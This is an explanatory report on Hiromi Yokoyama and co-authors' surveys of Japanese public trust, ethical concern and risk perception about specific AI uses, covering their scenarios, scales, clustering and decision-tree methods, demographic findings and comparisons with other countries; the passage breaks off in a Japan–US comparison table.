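# What Hiromi Yokoyama's surveys found about Japanese public trust and risk perception of AI

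## What the surveys measured and whom they asked

Since 2020 Hiromi Yokoyama of the University of Tokyo and her co-authors have surveyed the public in Japan and other countries about artificial intelligence (AI). They usually describe a particular use of AI, such as a weapon that acts without a human operator or a website that recommends products, and ask respondents to judge that use rather than AI as a whole. Most of the surveys use the ELSI framework, which covers the ethical, legal and social issues that a technology raises.

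Yokoyama took a doctorate in physics in 2004, with research on neutrino oscillations, and then moved into science and technology studies, the field that examines how science and society affect each other. She has been a professor at the University of Tokyo since 2017. The lead author of the AI papers is often someone else, most often Yuko Ikkatai of Kanazawa University or Tilman Hartwig, who was an assistant professor at the University of Tokyo when the first papers came out. Kavli IPMU, the physics and mathematics institute where Yokoyama holds her post, hosts her publication list, which includes these surveys on AI:

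- Ikkatai and colleagues, *Octagon Measurement* (2022): four uses of AI; Japan.
- Hartwig and Ikkatai, *Artificial intelligence ELSI score for science and technology* (2022): the same four uses; Japan and the United States.
- Ikkatai and colleagues, *Segmentation of ethics, legal, and social issues (ELSI) related to AI* (2022): the same four uses; Japan, the United States and Germany.
- Ikkatai and colleagues, *The relationship between the attitudes of the use of AI and diversity awareness* (2024): AI for voices, recruiting, faces and immigration; Japan, the United States, Germany and South Korea.
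- A team centred on the Technical University of Munich, *Attitudes Toward Facial Analysis AI* (2024): Argentina, Kenya, Japan and the United States.
- Yunbin Cho and colleagues, *Linking public awareness to RRI pathways for sustainable AI* (2025): awareness of AI's environmental cost; Japan and South Korea. (RRI stands for responsible research and innovation.)
- Shotaro Kinoshita and colleagues, *Cross-National Ethical Concerns Toward AI-Based Well-Being Measurement* (2025): AI that estimates how happy people are from biometric data; Finland, Germany, Japan and the United States.

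The list omits a related survey that Yokoyama co-authored. In *AIを用いた避難支援システムに対する認知*, Yoneyama, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked residents of Tokyo about an AI system that guides people to safety in a disaster and compared it with nine other systems. The 2026 work on AI named in Yokoyama's profile is an analysis of why Japan has promoted AI more than it has regulated it, and the profile mentions no new survey for that work.

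### Trust, agreement, concern and risk

The octagon paper reached English-speaking readers through the University of Tokyo's press release *Measuring trust in AI* (2022), which has a subheading about how "public trust in AI varies greatly depending on the application". Later in the release, Yokoyama discusses the results in terms of risk perception. The paper's abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Octagon Measurement*, uses agreement with using AI, anxiety and risk to describe the same set of answers. Trust, agreement, anxiety and perceived risk are different things, so the meaning of the results depends on which one respondents were rating.

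Trust is a judgement about people and institutions. In *AIのガバナンス 知っておきたい３つの論点*, a 2023 set of slides for Japan's health ministry, Yokoyama says that confidence in a technology rests on researchers, companies and government. Following social psychology, she ties trust to a party's competence and intentions, and adds that shared values matter when that party manages the risk. Agreement is approval of a given use of AI, or of research towards it. Ethical concern is the view that a use is wrong, unfair or in need of more care than it gets. Perceived risk is a sense of how dangerous or frightening something is. Someone could approve of crime prediction but think the law on it inadequate and distrust the police force that runs it.

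In December 2023, Yoneyama and colleagues surveyed 1,000 people aged 20 to 69 from an online panel, meaning people who have registered with a survey company to answer questionnaires. Respondents rated ten AI systems on separate five-point scales for danger, dread and ethical problems, among other things. About 49% considered payment by face scan dangerous, while 35% saw an ethical problem in it. For software that predicts whether an offender will reoffend, 29% saw danger and 45% saw an ethical problem. The researchers then used factor analysis, a technique for finding a few underlying dimensions behind many related answers. They found two, which they labelled "ethical issues" and "dread", and which together accounted for about 80% of the variation in the items they included.

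The same survey has a direct question about trust. Respondents said how far they trusted three kinds of organisation to manage the risks of AI:

| Organisation | Trust | Distrust | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government offices | 23.9% | 36.6% | 39.5% |
| Universities | 26.8% | 25.8% | 47.4% |
| Companies | 21.6% | 30.3% | 48.1% |

About 70% of respondents still held government offices responsible for managing those risks, compared with 67% for companies and 55% for universities, even though government offices also drew the most distrust. The sample covers only Tokyo, and the question concerns risk management in general, so the figures cannot show whom people would trust with any particular system. By contrast, none of the three questionnaires from 2022 included a question about trust. They mainly measured ethical concern, with one question on agreement.

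### The four original scenarios

All three 2022 papers use the same four scenarios. Each scenario is a short text in which a researcher in information science describes one use of AI, its benefits and the worries it raises.

In the dead singer scenario, AI analyses the singer's voice and behaviour so that a virtual version can perform new songs. The worry is that the singer never gave permission and that the project may harm their reputation. The singer is unnamed, but Hartwig and Ikkatai modelled the scenario on Misora Hibari, a famous Japanese singer who died in 1989 and whose recreated voice and hologram performed a new song on national television in 2019. Many Japanese respondents will have had that broadcast in mind, while respondents elsewhere almost certainly did not.

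In the shopping recommendations scenario, AI predicts what customers like from their purchase histories and keyword searches. Customers find suitable products more easily, but companies may steer their behaviour without their knowledge. In the autonomous weapons scenario, unmanned weapons act on their own. They keep soldiers out of dangerous operations and may strike with greater deadly force, but they raise questions about the ethics of AI killing people and who is liable for a malfunction. In the crime prediction scenario, AI analyses credit card records, security camera footage and similar data to predict crimes such as theft and murder. The authorities could then restrict people whom the system marks as likely offenders, but according to the text, the fairness of such monitoring and restriction is under debate.

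According to Kanazawa University's *AI技術に対する社会の態度を「オクタゴン測定」で数値化* (2022), the Japanese press release on the octagon paper, the researcher then asks the respondent, "Should I continue this AI research?" So respondents were judging a research project as much as a product on the market.

The wording leans a little towards approval. In the English versions that Hartwig and Ikkatai print, the worries in every scenario are followed by a statement that companies, armies or others already use this technology or something close to it, and the researcher ends by expressing a belief that society will accept it. Readers who are told that a technology already exists and is gaining acceptance may object less. Because all four scenarios share this pattern, it probably affects comparisons between them less than claims about the public's absolute level of worry.

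### The octagon measurement

For the first survey, the team needed ethical questions that would apply to any use of AI. It took them from Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard University, who compared 36 sets of AI guidelines in 2020 and found eight common themes: privacy, accountability, safety and security, transparency (including whether anyone can explain a system's decisions), fairness without discrimination, human control over the technology, professional responsibility, and the promotion of human values. Respondents rated each scenario on all eight themes, and the team plotted the average ratings on an eight-sided chart, hence the name.

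The scale measures ethical concern from 1 to 5. According to Kanazawa University, 1 means that things are fine as they are, 2 that the matter needs slightly more care than now, 3 considerably more, 4 very much more and 5 extremely more. Four of the five options call for more care, and none lets respondents say that developers are already too cautious. The averages are useful for comparing scenarios or themes, but a score of 3 does not put the public halfway between approval and rejection.

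A survey company questioned 1,029 people in Japan (510 women and 519 men), in their twenties to sixties, between 10 and 14 September 2020. The sample reflected the age distribution of the population.

Some of the themes are abstract, and few people outside the field have a ready opinion on how "professional responsibility" applies to a virtual singer. According to the paper's abstract, the eight themes "need to be carefully explained to the participants". Hartwig said in the University of Tokyo release that many topics within AI had needed more explanation than the team expected. Part of the difference in responses between two themes may therefore come from how respondents understood the words.

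### The ELSI score

The octagon has eight questions per scenario, which is a lot for a quick survey, and its themes come from AI guidelines, so they do not transfer easily to other technologies. The group therefore also developed a more general scale based on the ELSI framework. This framework dates from 1990, when the Human Genome Project in the United States began to spend about 3% (later 5%) of its research budget on ethical, legal and social questions.

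Hartwig and Ikkatai adapted their questions from a scale that R. Eric Reidenbach and Donald Robin published for business ethics. That scale has eight items in three dimensions: moral equity (is it fair and right?), relativism (does the culture accept it?) and contractualism (does it break an unspoken promise?). These correspond fairly well to ethics, society and law. Hartwig and Ikkatai reworded some items, added others and began with a plain question about agreement, for a total of 13 items.

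| Part | Derived from | What respondents rated |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | new question | whether they agree with the research |
| Ethics | moral equity | fairness; whether it makes sense; ethical correctness; impact on the future |
| Society | relativism | how it looks from a cultural, traditional, religious and public perspective |
| Law | contractualism | explanation to society; explanation to individuals; transparency; policies and laws |

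Each item has a seven-point scale on which higher numbers are more negative. For the 12 items after the first, only the two ends are labeled, for example "very fair" at 1 and "not fair at all" at 7. Option 4 is the midpoint and means neither approval nor disapproval.

The first item measures agreement and the other 12 measure concern. Respondents can, on average, agree with research and still be concerned about it. For example, Japanese respondents leaned very slightly towards agreeing with the research on shopping recommendations (3.85) but rated the policies and laws around it as insufficient (4.43).

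The research company Cross Marketing drew both samples from people registered with it and matched them to each country's population on age, gender and location. In Japan, 1,108 people answered between 2 and 4 September 2020, and in the United States, 1,063 answered between 7 and 15 September. The two papers use data collected separately, since the Japanese fieldwork ended six days before the octagon survey began.

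Each person answered 13 questions about each of four scenarios, 52 in total, so Hartwig and Ikkatai looked for a shorter version. Correlations did not show which items to drop, because all 12 concern items correlated strongly with the total score (0.77 to 0.92). The researchers then used decision trees, which classify an answer as positive or negative through a series of splits on other answers. For each of the 52 answers, they trained one tree on the remaining 51 and noted which items helped most. The most useful were ethical correctness, the traditional perspective, and policies and laws. Fairness was also useful but largely overlapped with ethical correctness.

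As a check, Hartwig and Ikkatai tried every possible set of three items in a linear regression that predicted the other ten. The best tenth of these models tended to include one item from each part of the questionnaire, which supports choosing one ethical, one social and one legal question. Both methods used the same respondents, though, and the trees were trained only on clear answers (1 or 2 against 6 or 7). This excluded about 60% of the sample, although they report that it did not affect their final results. They left it to a later study to test whether three items give the same results as 13.

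### The ELSI segments

The third paper treats the three remaining items, ethics, tradition and law, as coordinates, so each answer to a scenario becomes a point in three-dimensional space. The team then applied k-means clustering, which places a chosen number of centres among the points and moves them until each point is grouped with its nearest centre. They concluded that four groups fitted best and named them Positive, Less skeptical of laws, Skeptical of laws, and Negative.

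Yokoyama gives the exact grouping rule in her slides for the health ministry. The three ratings add up to a sum between 3 and 21. Answers with a sum below 10 go in group 1 (positive), and those with a sum above 16 go in group 4 (negative). Answers with a sum from 10 to 16 go in group 3 (worried about law) if the law rating is above 4, and in group 2 (less worried about law) if it is 4 or lower.

A respondent might rate crime prediction 5 on ethics, 4 on tradition and 7 on law. These ratings add up to 16, and an answer counts as negative only if the sum is above 16, so this one is not negative. Because the law rating is above 4, the answer falls in group 3. If the ethics rating were 6, the sum would be 17 and the answer would count as negative.

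The cut-offs place someone who picks the midpoint every time, with a sum of 12 and a law rating of 4, in group 2, among those less worried about law, even though that person has expressed no opinion on law. Japanese respondents chose the midpoint for 36% of their answers in the ELSI score survey, so the size of group 2 in Japan needs careful interpretation. The cut-offs are also uneven, because a sum counts as positive from three points below the neutral 12 but as negative only from five points above it. A high law rating means that the respondent considers existing policies and laws insufficient, not that they want the technology banned or believe it to be illegal.

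The rule classifies each respondent's answers separately for each scenario, although the segments are often described as four groups of people. One person can be positive about shopping recommendations and negative about weapons. Yokoyama's slides mention 13,024 points, which is four scenarios times 3,256 respondents.

The paper does not reuse the ELSI score data. Kanazawa University's Japanese press release, *ＡＩの倫理的・法的・社会的課題（ＥＬＳＩ）のセグメントを提案* (2022), reports new samples from June 2021 of 1,075 people in Japan, 1,095 in the United States and 1,086 in Germany, which add up to the paper's total of 3,256. The University of Tokyo's *Researchers develop a new way to see how people feel* adds that the samples reflected each country's population for age, gender and location. Where the two papers agree, a fluke in one sample is therefore an unlikely explanation. But the scenarios, the three items and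 the core authors are the same, so if a scenario's wording biased answers in 2020, it presumably did so again in 2021.

### Limits of the samples and the questions

Everyone in these three studies answered online, and nobody was older than 69. Hartwig and Ikkatai consider the age limit a gap because age was related to attitudes, and they recommend including people over 70 in future. Matching on age, gender and location also does not ensure that a sample is representative in other ways. In Hartwig and Ikkatai's Japanese sample, 45% reported a university or graduate school education, and the company did not match on education or interest in technology.

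The same authors stress that the four scenarios do not represent AI in general either. In their decision trees, the best predictors of a person's answer about the dead singer's voice were usually that person's other answers about the singer, and seldom their answers about shopping, weapons or crime. An average over the four scenarios therefore combines four rather separate opinions, and choosing different scenarios could change it.

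The questions were closed, so respondents picked a number on the researchers' scale and could not explain their answers. The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed nuances that interviews would bring out. Someone who had weighed both sides and someone who had never thought about the matter could both answer 4, and their scores would not show the difference.

The data are also old for research on AI. Respondents gave the answers behind the three papers in September 2020 and June 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By December 2023, just over half of the Tokyo residents whom Yoneyama and colleagues surveyed knew the term "generative AI", but only 5% knew "hallucination", the word for errors that a model presents as fact.

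## Which uses of AI the Japanese public finds most troubling

Of the four original scenarios, autonomous weapons trouble Japanese respondents most. According to Kanazawa University, weapons received high scores for ethical concern on all of the octagon survey's eight themes except privacy. The exception makes sense because the text about weapons does not mention personal data, which shopping recommendations and crime prediction both depend on. It also suggests that respondents considered each theme separately instead of giving a use they disliked a bad score on everything. Yokoyama said in the University of Tokyo release that she had expected far more scepticism about weapons than about the other three uses.

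The ELSI score survey allows a closer comparison. The table below gives Japanese averages from Hartwig and Ikkatai on a scale from 1 (most positive) to 7 (most negative), with 4 as the midpoint. The first and last columns each cover one question, while the ethics, society and law columns each average the published results for four.

| Scenario | Agreement with the research | Ethics | Society | Law | Policies and laws only |
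|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 4.84 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 5.09 |
| Crime prediction | 4.10 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 4.68 |
| Dead singer's voice | 4.08 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.46 |
| Shopping recommendations | 3.85 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.43 |

Only weapons have an average clearly on the disagreeing side of the scale, and all 13 of their ratings are above 4.5. The averages for the other three uses are within 0.15 of the midpoint, and crime prediction and the dead singer's voice differ by only 0.02, which is too little to rank one above the other. Respondents also expected weapons research to have a negative impact on the future (4.76), but leaned slightly towards expecting a positive impact from the singer (3.90), crime prediction (3.87) and shopping (3.71).

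Even so, 4.84 is less than one point from neutral. All of the averages are close to 4 because Japanese respondents chose the midpoint so often, and a good number of people could still approve of the research with an average of 4.84. The survey shows that weapons are the least popular of the four uses, but not that the public generally rejects them.

### Dissatisfaction with law and policy

In all four scenarios, Japanese respondents gave the most negative of their 13 ratings to whether policies and laws are sufficient. Dissatisfaction with the law also explains most of the difference between their ratings of crime prediction and the dead singer's voice. They rated the two almost equally on agreement, ethics and society, but were more dissatisfied with the legal side of crime prediction, which includes how well the system is explained to the people it affects.

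Part of this pattern may come from the wording of the questions. On most of the other items, the negative end of the scale is a strong statement, such as "extremely unfavorable from a cultural perspective". On the legal items it is only "insufficient", which a mildly dissatisfied person can choose more easily. But American respondents answered the same items in English and did not give the law question their most negative rating in any scenario, so the wording probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

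A high rating on this question may also come either from respondents who know the rules and find them weak or from those who have never heard of any. Hartwig and Ikkatai suggest that answers depend on both a country's regulations and how well informed the public is about them. These two causes call for different responses, since new legislation would not reassure people who are unaware of it.

Based on the answers on law in the segments study, Ikkatai calls for "thorough discussions about the legal and policy issues surrounding AI" in Lab Manager's *A New Way to See How People Feel about Artificial Intelligence*. According to the same article, Japanese guidelines emphasise regulation and reducing people's concerns. In 2026, by contrast, Yokoyama described Japan's approach as light-touch AI governance.

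### Why people disagreed about the dead singer's voice

An average close to the midpoint can mean that most people have no strong view, or that strong views on both sides cancel out. There is separate evidence of strong views about the dead singer's voice. Ikeya, Ikkatai and Yokoyama (2023) studied how people reacted to the real case behind the scenario, the broadcaster NHK's recreation of Misora Hibari, in *AI美空ひばりは人々にいかに経験されたか*.

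NHK first showed the recreated singer in a documentary on 29 September 2019 and then in its New Year's Eve song programme. On 19 January 2020 the singer-songwriter Tatsuro Yamashita called the project a desecration, and public argument followed. Posts from December, when NHK repeated the documentary, were fairly positive, but more of the January posts were critical. ELSI score survey respondents read their scenario about eight months after this dispute.

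For this qualitative study, the researchers collected 62 tweets, eight newspaper items with viewers' reactions, and an interview with the actress Meiko Nakamura, a close friend of the singer. They divided these texts into about 300 fragments, labelled each one and grouped the labels into ten categories of experience. They organised the categories using the French philosopher Vladimir Jankélévitch's distinction between death in the first person (my own), the second person (that of someone close to me) and the third person (anyone else's).

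People who felt close to Misora reacted in opposite ways. Some felt reunited with her. An 89-year-old viewer wrote to a newspaper that Misora had truly been there and that the new song had brought tears. Others rejected the recreation because they had been close to her. Nakamura admired the technology and the work behind it, but disliked the result and wanted the real Misora to be there singing.

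People with no such attachment had a similar range of reactions. One knew Misora mainly from a textbook, was used to synthetic singing voices and was surprised that anyone spoke of desecration. Another objected that the project ignored the singer's own will, since a living Misora would have chosen her songs and how to sing them. Some viewers treated the recreation mainly as a technical achievement, while others asked critical questions, such as why a talking portrait of Beethoven seems less strange. Still others responded more to other viewers or to the people who made the recreation than to the recreation itself.

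These findings make it plausible that the average of 4.08 hides disagreement, but they cannot show how common each reaction was. The 62 tweets are not a representative sample of the public, and the researchers had to infer each person's closeness to Misora from the tweets. They recommend a quantitative survey based on their categories and interviews that take people's backgrounds into account.

### AI that measures well-being

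The original scenarios differ in both technology and purpose, so it is hard to tell which of the two people object to. A newer four-country study of well-being measurement comes closer to separating them. Kinoshita and colleagues used the octagon themes to ask about a single kind of system, which works from biometric data (measurements of the body), in several settings.

According to Kavli IPMU's publication list, healthcare uses met the least resistance and governance uses the most. The Japanese version of the summary is more specific about governance, describing low acceptance of systems that lead to surveillance. Acceptance of the same kind of measurement therefore depended on who would use it and why. People may see only risk in a government that monitors their mood, without the benefit they can expect from a doctor who does so.

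This order combines answers from all four countries, so it is weaker evidence about Japan than the averages from the ELSI score survey. But it fits the Japanese answers on crime prediction, where respondents saw a future benefit but were dissatisfied with the rules for a system that would monitor people and restrict some of them.

### How far the order depends on wording

The results on crime prediction most clearly suggest that a question's wording affects the answers. Hartwig and Ikkatai cite a 2020 survey by Hosotsubo and colleagues in which 70% of Japanese respondents favoured using AI to predict signs of a crime. Responses to Hartwig and Ikkatai's own scenario averaged 4.10, slightly on the disagreeing side.

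The two surveys described different AI systems. In Hosotsubo and colleagues' survey, the AI used surveillance camera images and information from witnesses. The other survey's scenario adds credit card records, restrictions on likely offenders and a mention of the debate about them, and its researcher looks forward to technology "that goes further into personal privacy". These details gave respondents more reasons to object.

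The two results may also be closer than they look, because one is a percentage and the other an average. If 70% of people mildly agreed with the research (3 on the scale) and 30% strongly disagreed (7), the average would be 4.2. Such a sharp split is unlikely, given how many Japanese respondents chose the midpoint, but an average of 4.10 does not by itself rule out majority support. Measuring the effect of wording would require an experiment that gave different versions of the text to randomly chosen groups.

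Survey results about recreating the dead also vary. Ikeya and colleagues report that 47% of respondents to a survey by Miraikan, a science museum in Tokyo, wanted to use AI to recreate someone who had died, and that many were interested in sharing memories with that person. In a web survey covering Japan and the United States by the company Whatever, only 23.3% wanted to "revive" a dead person with AI, computer graphics and that person's data. Of the 240 people who said yes, 80% had a relative in mind. In the scenario, by contrast, a company brings back a famous singer for business without permission. Support for one of these projects is weak evidence of support for the others.

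Weapons' place at the top looks more secure. Their average for agreement is 0.74 higher than crime prediction's, and all four texts share the same structure. But the weapons text lists deadlier attacks among the benefits, and a system that only intercepts incoming missiles might well have drawn a milder response.

### Comparison with other research

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications from 2011 to 2025 on public attitudes to AI. It found more support where people think AI adds to human abilities, as in medical diagnosis, and more scepticism where it seems to replace human judgement or threaten civil liberties, as in security and surveillance. This matches the order in the well-being study and is consistent with the strong concern about weapons. The match is only approximate for Japan, since 6% of the publications covered Japan and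 28% covered the United States.

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, asked 589 people in the United States about a much longer list of 100 ways to use or treat AI, and tried to explain why some were more acceptable than others. Each person saw 12 of them, ticked which of five qualities applied to each (risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural, reducing accountability) and rated how acceptable it was. Differences between the uses accounted for about 37% of the variation in ratings, which supports the decision by Yokoyama's group to ask about specific uses. Together, the five qualities predicted very accurately how acceptable the public found each use.

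If the same qualities matter in Japan, they would help explain why respondents judged weapons differently from other uses of AI. The weapons scenario describes an obvious danger and leaves open who is liable for a malfunction, and Japanese respondents saw little future benefit to offset this. Benefit may matter most. Eriksson and colleagues cite a German study of 71 AI scenarios by Brauner and colleagues (2025), in which perceived benefits influenced overall judgement more than perceived risks did.

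The studies that Eriksson and colleagues cite also show that attitudes differ within a single sector. In healthcare, people accept AI more readily for administrative or supporting tasks than for diagnosis and treatment without a doctor. In public services, they view it more favourably for settling refugees than for deciding parole. The well-being study found low resistance to healthcare AI that measures how patients feel, and this finding may therefore not extend to AI that decides how to treat them.

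## How age, gender and knowledge of AI relate to concern

In the octagon survey, older people, women and people who knew more about AI tended to be more concerned. Studies of other technologies had already found this pattern. Yokoyama said in the University of Tokyo release that she had expected something different because AI has become so common, but "surprisingly we saw similar trends here". The pattern is much more consistent for age than for gender or knowledge.

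### Age

Older respondents to the octagon survey were more negative in all four scenarios, according to Kanazawa University. The segments study found a similar relationship in new samples nine months later. The university's release on that study describes the relationship as statistically significant overall, with small differences between scenarios. The segments result combines respondents from Japan, the United States and Germany, so the octagon survey is better evidence for Japan.

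Hartwig and Ikkatai suggest that older people had less exposure to AI growing up and are therefore more sceptical than younger people, who use it every day. This attributes the difference to generation, but ageing could also produce it if people become warier of new technology as they get older, whatever they grew up with.

A single survey cannot separate the effect of ageing from that of generation, because everyone of the same age also belongs to the same generation. Researchers would have to repeat the questions over decades and compare, for example, 65-year-olds in 2020 with 65-year-olds in 2040. Even then, events in between could have changed the views of all age groups. If generation is the cause, concern should fall as younger people replace older ones, but if ageing is the cause, today's young people will become more concerned.

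The samples included no one over 69, so the surveys cannot show whether concern keeps rising after that age. They may also understate the age difference, because older people who register with an online survey company are probably more comfortable with technology than others their age.

### Gender

The detailed results in Kanazawa University's octagon release show women as more concerned than men in only some scenarios and on some of the eight themes, although its opening states the difference without qualification. *Ever heard of ethical AI?* (2022), a study of German public opinion that summarises the octagon paper, likewise reports a significant relationship with gender in only some scenarios. The release on the segments study reports findings on age and knowledge, but does not mention gender.

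Hartwig and Ikkatai found that gender barely predicted respondents' answers. They contrast this with earlier international research, in which men were more likely than women to consider AI good for society.

### Knowledge of AI

Knowledge of AI, like gender, was related to attitudes on some themes and scenarios in the octagon survey, where people who knew more were more negative. In the segments study, respondents who understood AI better were more likely to have concerns about the law. Someone who knows how an AI system works may more easily notice gaps in existing rules, such as who is liable when an autonomous weapon malfunctions.

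Hartwig and Ikkatai offer the more general explanation that most people can easily see the benefits of AI, but its drawbacks are subtler. To recognise them, a person may need to understand how data can be biased, how developers choose the goal a system learns to pursue, or what personal data is worth. If so, learning about AI would mainly add reasons for caution. The surveys cannot confirm this, because people who already worry about AI may also read more about it.

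If the explanation is right, campaigns that teach people about AI may not reassure them. Better-informed people might instead ask for more specific protections, especially legal ones.

### How feature importance works

Hartwig and Ikkatai also measured how much each trait helps predict a person's answers. They used decision trees again, but this time based the predictions on traits such as age and income instead of the respondent's other answers. Each step in a tree splits a group of respondents in the way that most reduces entropy, a measure of how mixed their answers are. If *p* is the share of positive answers, entropy is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*). It is 0 when all the answers are the same and 1 when they are evenly divided.

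The worked example uses answers on whether research on autonomous weapons is favourable from a public perspective. The tree starts with 417 positive and 475 negative answers, which have an entropy of 0.997, and splits them by country. The Japanese answers (71 positive, 282 negative) have an entropy of 0.724, and the American answers (346 positive, 193 negative) have an entropy of 0.941. The average, weighted by the number of answers in each group, is 0.855. The split therefore reduces entropy by 0.997 − 0.855 = 0.142, and this reduction is attributed to country.

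A trait's feature importance is the sum of all such reductions, and splits that affect more answers count for more. Hartwig and Ikkatai repeated the calculation for all 52 questions, gave more weight to the more accurate trees and rescaled the results to add up to 100%:

| Trait | Feature importance |
|---|---|
| Country | 30.7% |
| Age | 29.5% |
| AI quiz score | 18.0% |
| Occupation | 6.5% |
| Number of children | 4.9% |
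| Household income | 4.3% |
| Hours of PC or smartphone use | 2.1% |
| Interest in science and technology | 1.8% |
| Education | 1.1% |
| Gender | 0.7% |
| Marital status | 0.3% |

### What the percentages cannot show

The 29.5% figure is age's share of the improvement that the trees achieved with these 11 traits, not the share of differences in opinion that age explains.

The trees also pool Japanese and American respondents, so the percentages don't describe Japan alone. In Hartwig and Ikkatai's diagram of the weapons example, the tree splits respondents by country, then immediately divides the Americans by age and the Japanese by quiz score. Age does not appear in the Japanese half. This is only one tree out of 52, and the octagon survey found an age effect among Japanese respondents in every scenario. Still, age could matter more in one country than in the other, and the pooled percentages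 would not show the difference.

The trees also leave out everyone who answered 3, 4 or 5. This excludes more Japanese respondents than American ones, because Japanese respondents chose the midpoint so often. The two samples were almost the same size, but the weapons tree contains 353 Japanese answers and 539 American ones.

Feature importance has no direction either. A high figure for the quiz would be equally possible if knowledge made people more positive. The direction has to come from elsewhere, and for weapons Yokoyama's slides for the health ministry supply it: opposition rises with both age and knowledge of AI. The counts in the weapons tree agree. Among Americans, 28% of the clear answers from people aged 45 or under were negative, compared with 46% from older people. The Japanese answers divide by quiz score as follows:

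| Correct quiz answers | Clear answers | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 33% |
| 1 or 2 | 128 | 73% |
| 3 | 204 | 89% |

This is useful evidence that the effect of knowledge holds within Japan. Japanese respondents scored higher on the quiz than Americans and were also more negative, so pooled data could have shown a link between knowledge and concern even if there was none within either country. But the table covers only one question, about the least popular scenario, and very few respondents had no correct answers.

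Finally, if two traits carry much the same information, a tree that uses one may gain little from the other. Hartwig and Ikkatai suspect that this happened to education, because the quiz score may already reflect its influence.

These limits help to explain why gender can matter in the octagon analysis but barely register here. That analysis covered only Japan and looked at each theme separately. With about 1,000 respondents, even a fairly small difference between men and women can be statistically significant. Feature importance measures how much gender helps to sort the answers to 52 questions in two countries, so a difference that appears in only a few of them has little effect on the total. If women tend to answer 5 where men answer 3, the trees do not detect the difference. Occupation may also partly stand in for gender, since the Japanese sample includes 164 housewives and househusbands,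 most of whom are probably women.

### The AI quiz

Since quiz score comes third in the ranking, a lot depends on three multiple-choice questions. AI experts and graduate students in Japan reviewed them before the survey. Each asks for the most appropriate description "as of today":

- What AI is: a robot that thinks and acts without human help; a program that makes decisions based on learning results; a computer that interacts with people; or a new type of smartphone.
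- What AI can do: make moral decisions on its own; understand and interpret human languages; develop software on its own; or have free will.
- Who develops AI: the government; information scientists and researchers; computer programs without human intervention; or everyone, using smartphones.

Hartwig and Ikkatai list the options without marking the correct ones. The intended answer is presumably the second in each case, so "It develops software on its own" apparently counted as wrong in 2020. It is hard to call that answer wrong in 2026, because AI agents can write large programs with little supervision. A respondent who chose it today might know more about AI than one who gave the intended answer.

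Yokoyama and her co-authors doubt that the quiz is good enough. They write that it is hard to phrase such questions and assess knowledge in a field that changes so quickly, and that researchers need to spend more time developing a general scale. The quiz was also rather easy for the Japanese sample. Almost half (545 of 1,108) answered all three questions correctly, so the score cannot distinguish an AI engineer from someone who reads the news.

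Careless respondents may also have affected the results. If the options appeared in the printed order, someone who clicked the first one every time would get no quiz questions right and give every scenario the most positive rating. This might explain some of the favourable answers among people who scored zero, but it is less likely to explain the gap between people with one or two correct answers and those with three.

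### Knowledge, use and interest

The survey tested people's knowledge of AI but did not ask how often they used it. The two can differ, since someone can use AI every day without knowing how it works, or understand it well and avoid it. The closest question asked about daily hours on a PC or smartphone, and it had a feature importance of only 2.1%. Someone who worked on spreadsheets all day would count as a heavy user on that question even if they never used AI.

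The proposed explanation for the age effect was therefore not tested directly. Japanese respondents aged 50 or older spent 2.6 hours a day on these devices, compared with 3.1 hours for the whole Japanese sample, but the figures do not show how much of that time involved AI.

The interest measure (1.8%) combines three questions about science and technology in general: how interested people are, whether they actively look for information, and whether they can find and understand it. *Ever heard of ethical AI?* reports that interest was significantly related to attitudes in some octagon scenarios, so the low figure does not rule out a small effect.

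None of these measures captures familiarity with today's chatbots. A person could get full marks on the quiz or fail it, regardless of how much they use chatbots.

### Newer surveys on generative AI

A later Japanese survey did include questions about use. Kanoh (2026), in *What Determines Acceptance of the Generative AI Age?*, analysed answers given in October 2023 by 1,528 people aged 20 to 42, whom the survey's organisers had drawn at random from resident registers. On a scale from 1 (not at all) to 10, respondents rated how much they welcomed the spread of generative AI.

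Men gave an average rating of 6.13 and women 5.14. The difference is statistically very clear, but gender accounts for only about 3% of the variation in ratings, so it is a poor guide to what any one person thinks.

Age made no significant difference. People aged 33 or under averaged 5.64, and those aged 34 or over averaged 5.43. This is weak evidence against the earlier age finding, because the survey included nobody over 42. Government figures that Kanoh cites suggest that age groups still differ in their exposure to the technology. In the fiscal 2024 survey, 26.7% of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 44.7% of those in their twenties.

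Having used generative AI, which 22% of the sample had done, was the most robust predictor of a welcoming attitude. Use may make people more comfortable with the technology, or people who already like it may be more willing to try it. This is compatible with the finding that people who know more about AI tend to be more concerned, because people can use AI without knowing much about it, and can welcome it while wanting stricter rules. In their written comments, respondents praised the technology's practical benefits and also called for privacy protection, clearer copyright rules and measures against misuse.

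The evidence on knowledge of AI is mixed. The 2024 four-country study by Ikkatai and colleagues again found more concern among people who know AI. But *Public perceptions of AI’s risks and benefits*, a 2025 conference abstract, reports that in a December 2023 survey of 1,377 people, those who knew more about AI expected greater benefits from it but were neither more nor less concerned about its risks. This does not fit Hartwig and Ikkatai's idea that knowing about AI mainly makes people aware of its drawbacks.

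The kind of question may explain part of the conflict. Yokoyama's group described specific uses and their possible harms, and a well-informed reader may take such a description more seriously than a general question about risk. The results also depend on how knowledge is measured. In the same 2023 survey, 75% of respondents said they did not know the meaning of any of seven terms, including "generative AI". Awareness of that term was much higher in Yoneyama and colleagues' Tokyo survey that month. This may be because Tokyo is not typical of Japan, and because people can recognise a term without being able to explain it.

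## How Japanese answers compare with those from other countries

The most detailed comparison is between Japan and the United States, the two countries in the ELSI score survey. Hartwig and Ikkatai found that Japanese respondents rated 50 of the survey's 52 items more negatively, on average, than American respondents did.

The table shows average agreement with the research, on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree), followed by the gaps between countries. A positive gap means Japanese respondents were more negative. The ethics, society and law columns each show the average of the published gaps for four questions.

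| Scenario | Agreement, Japan | Agreement, US | Gap in agreement | Ethics gap | Society gap | Law gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 4.84 | 3.92 | 0.92 | 1.21 | 0.95 | 1.31 |
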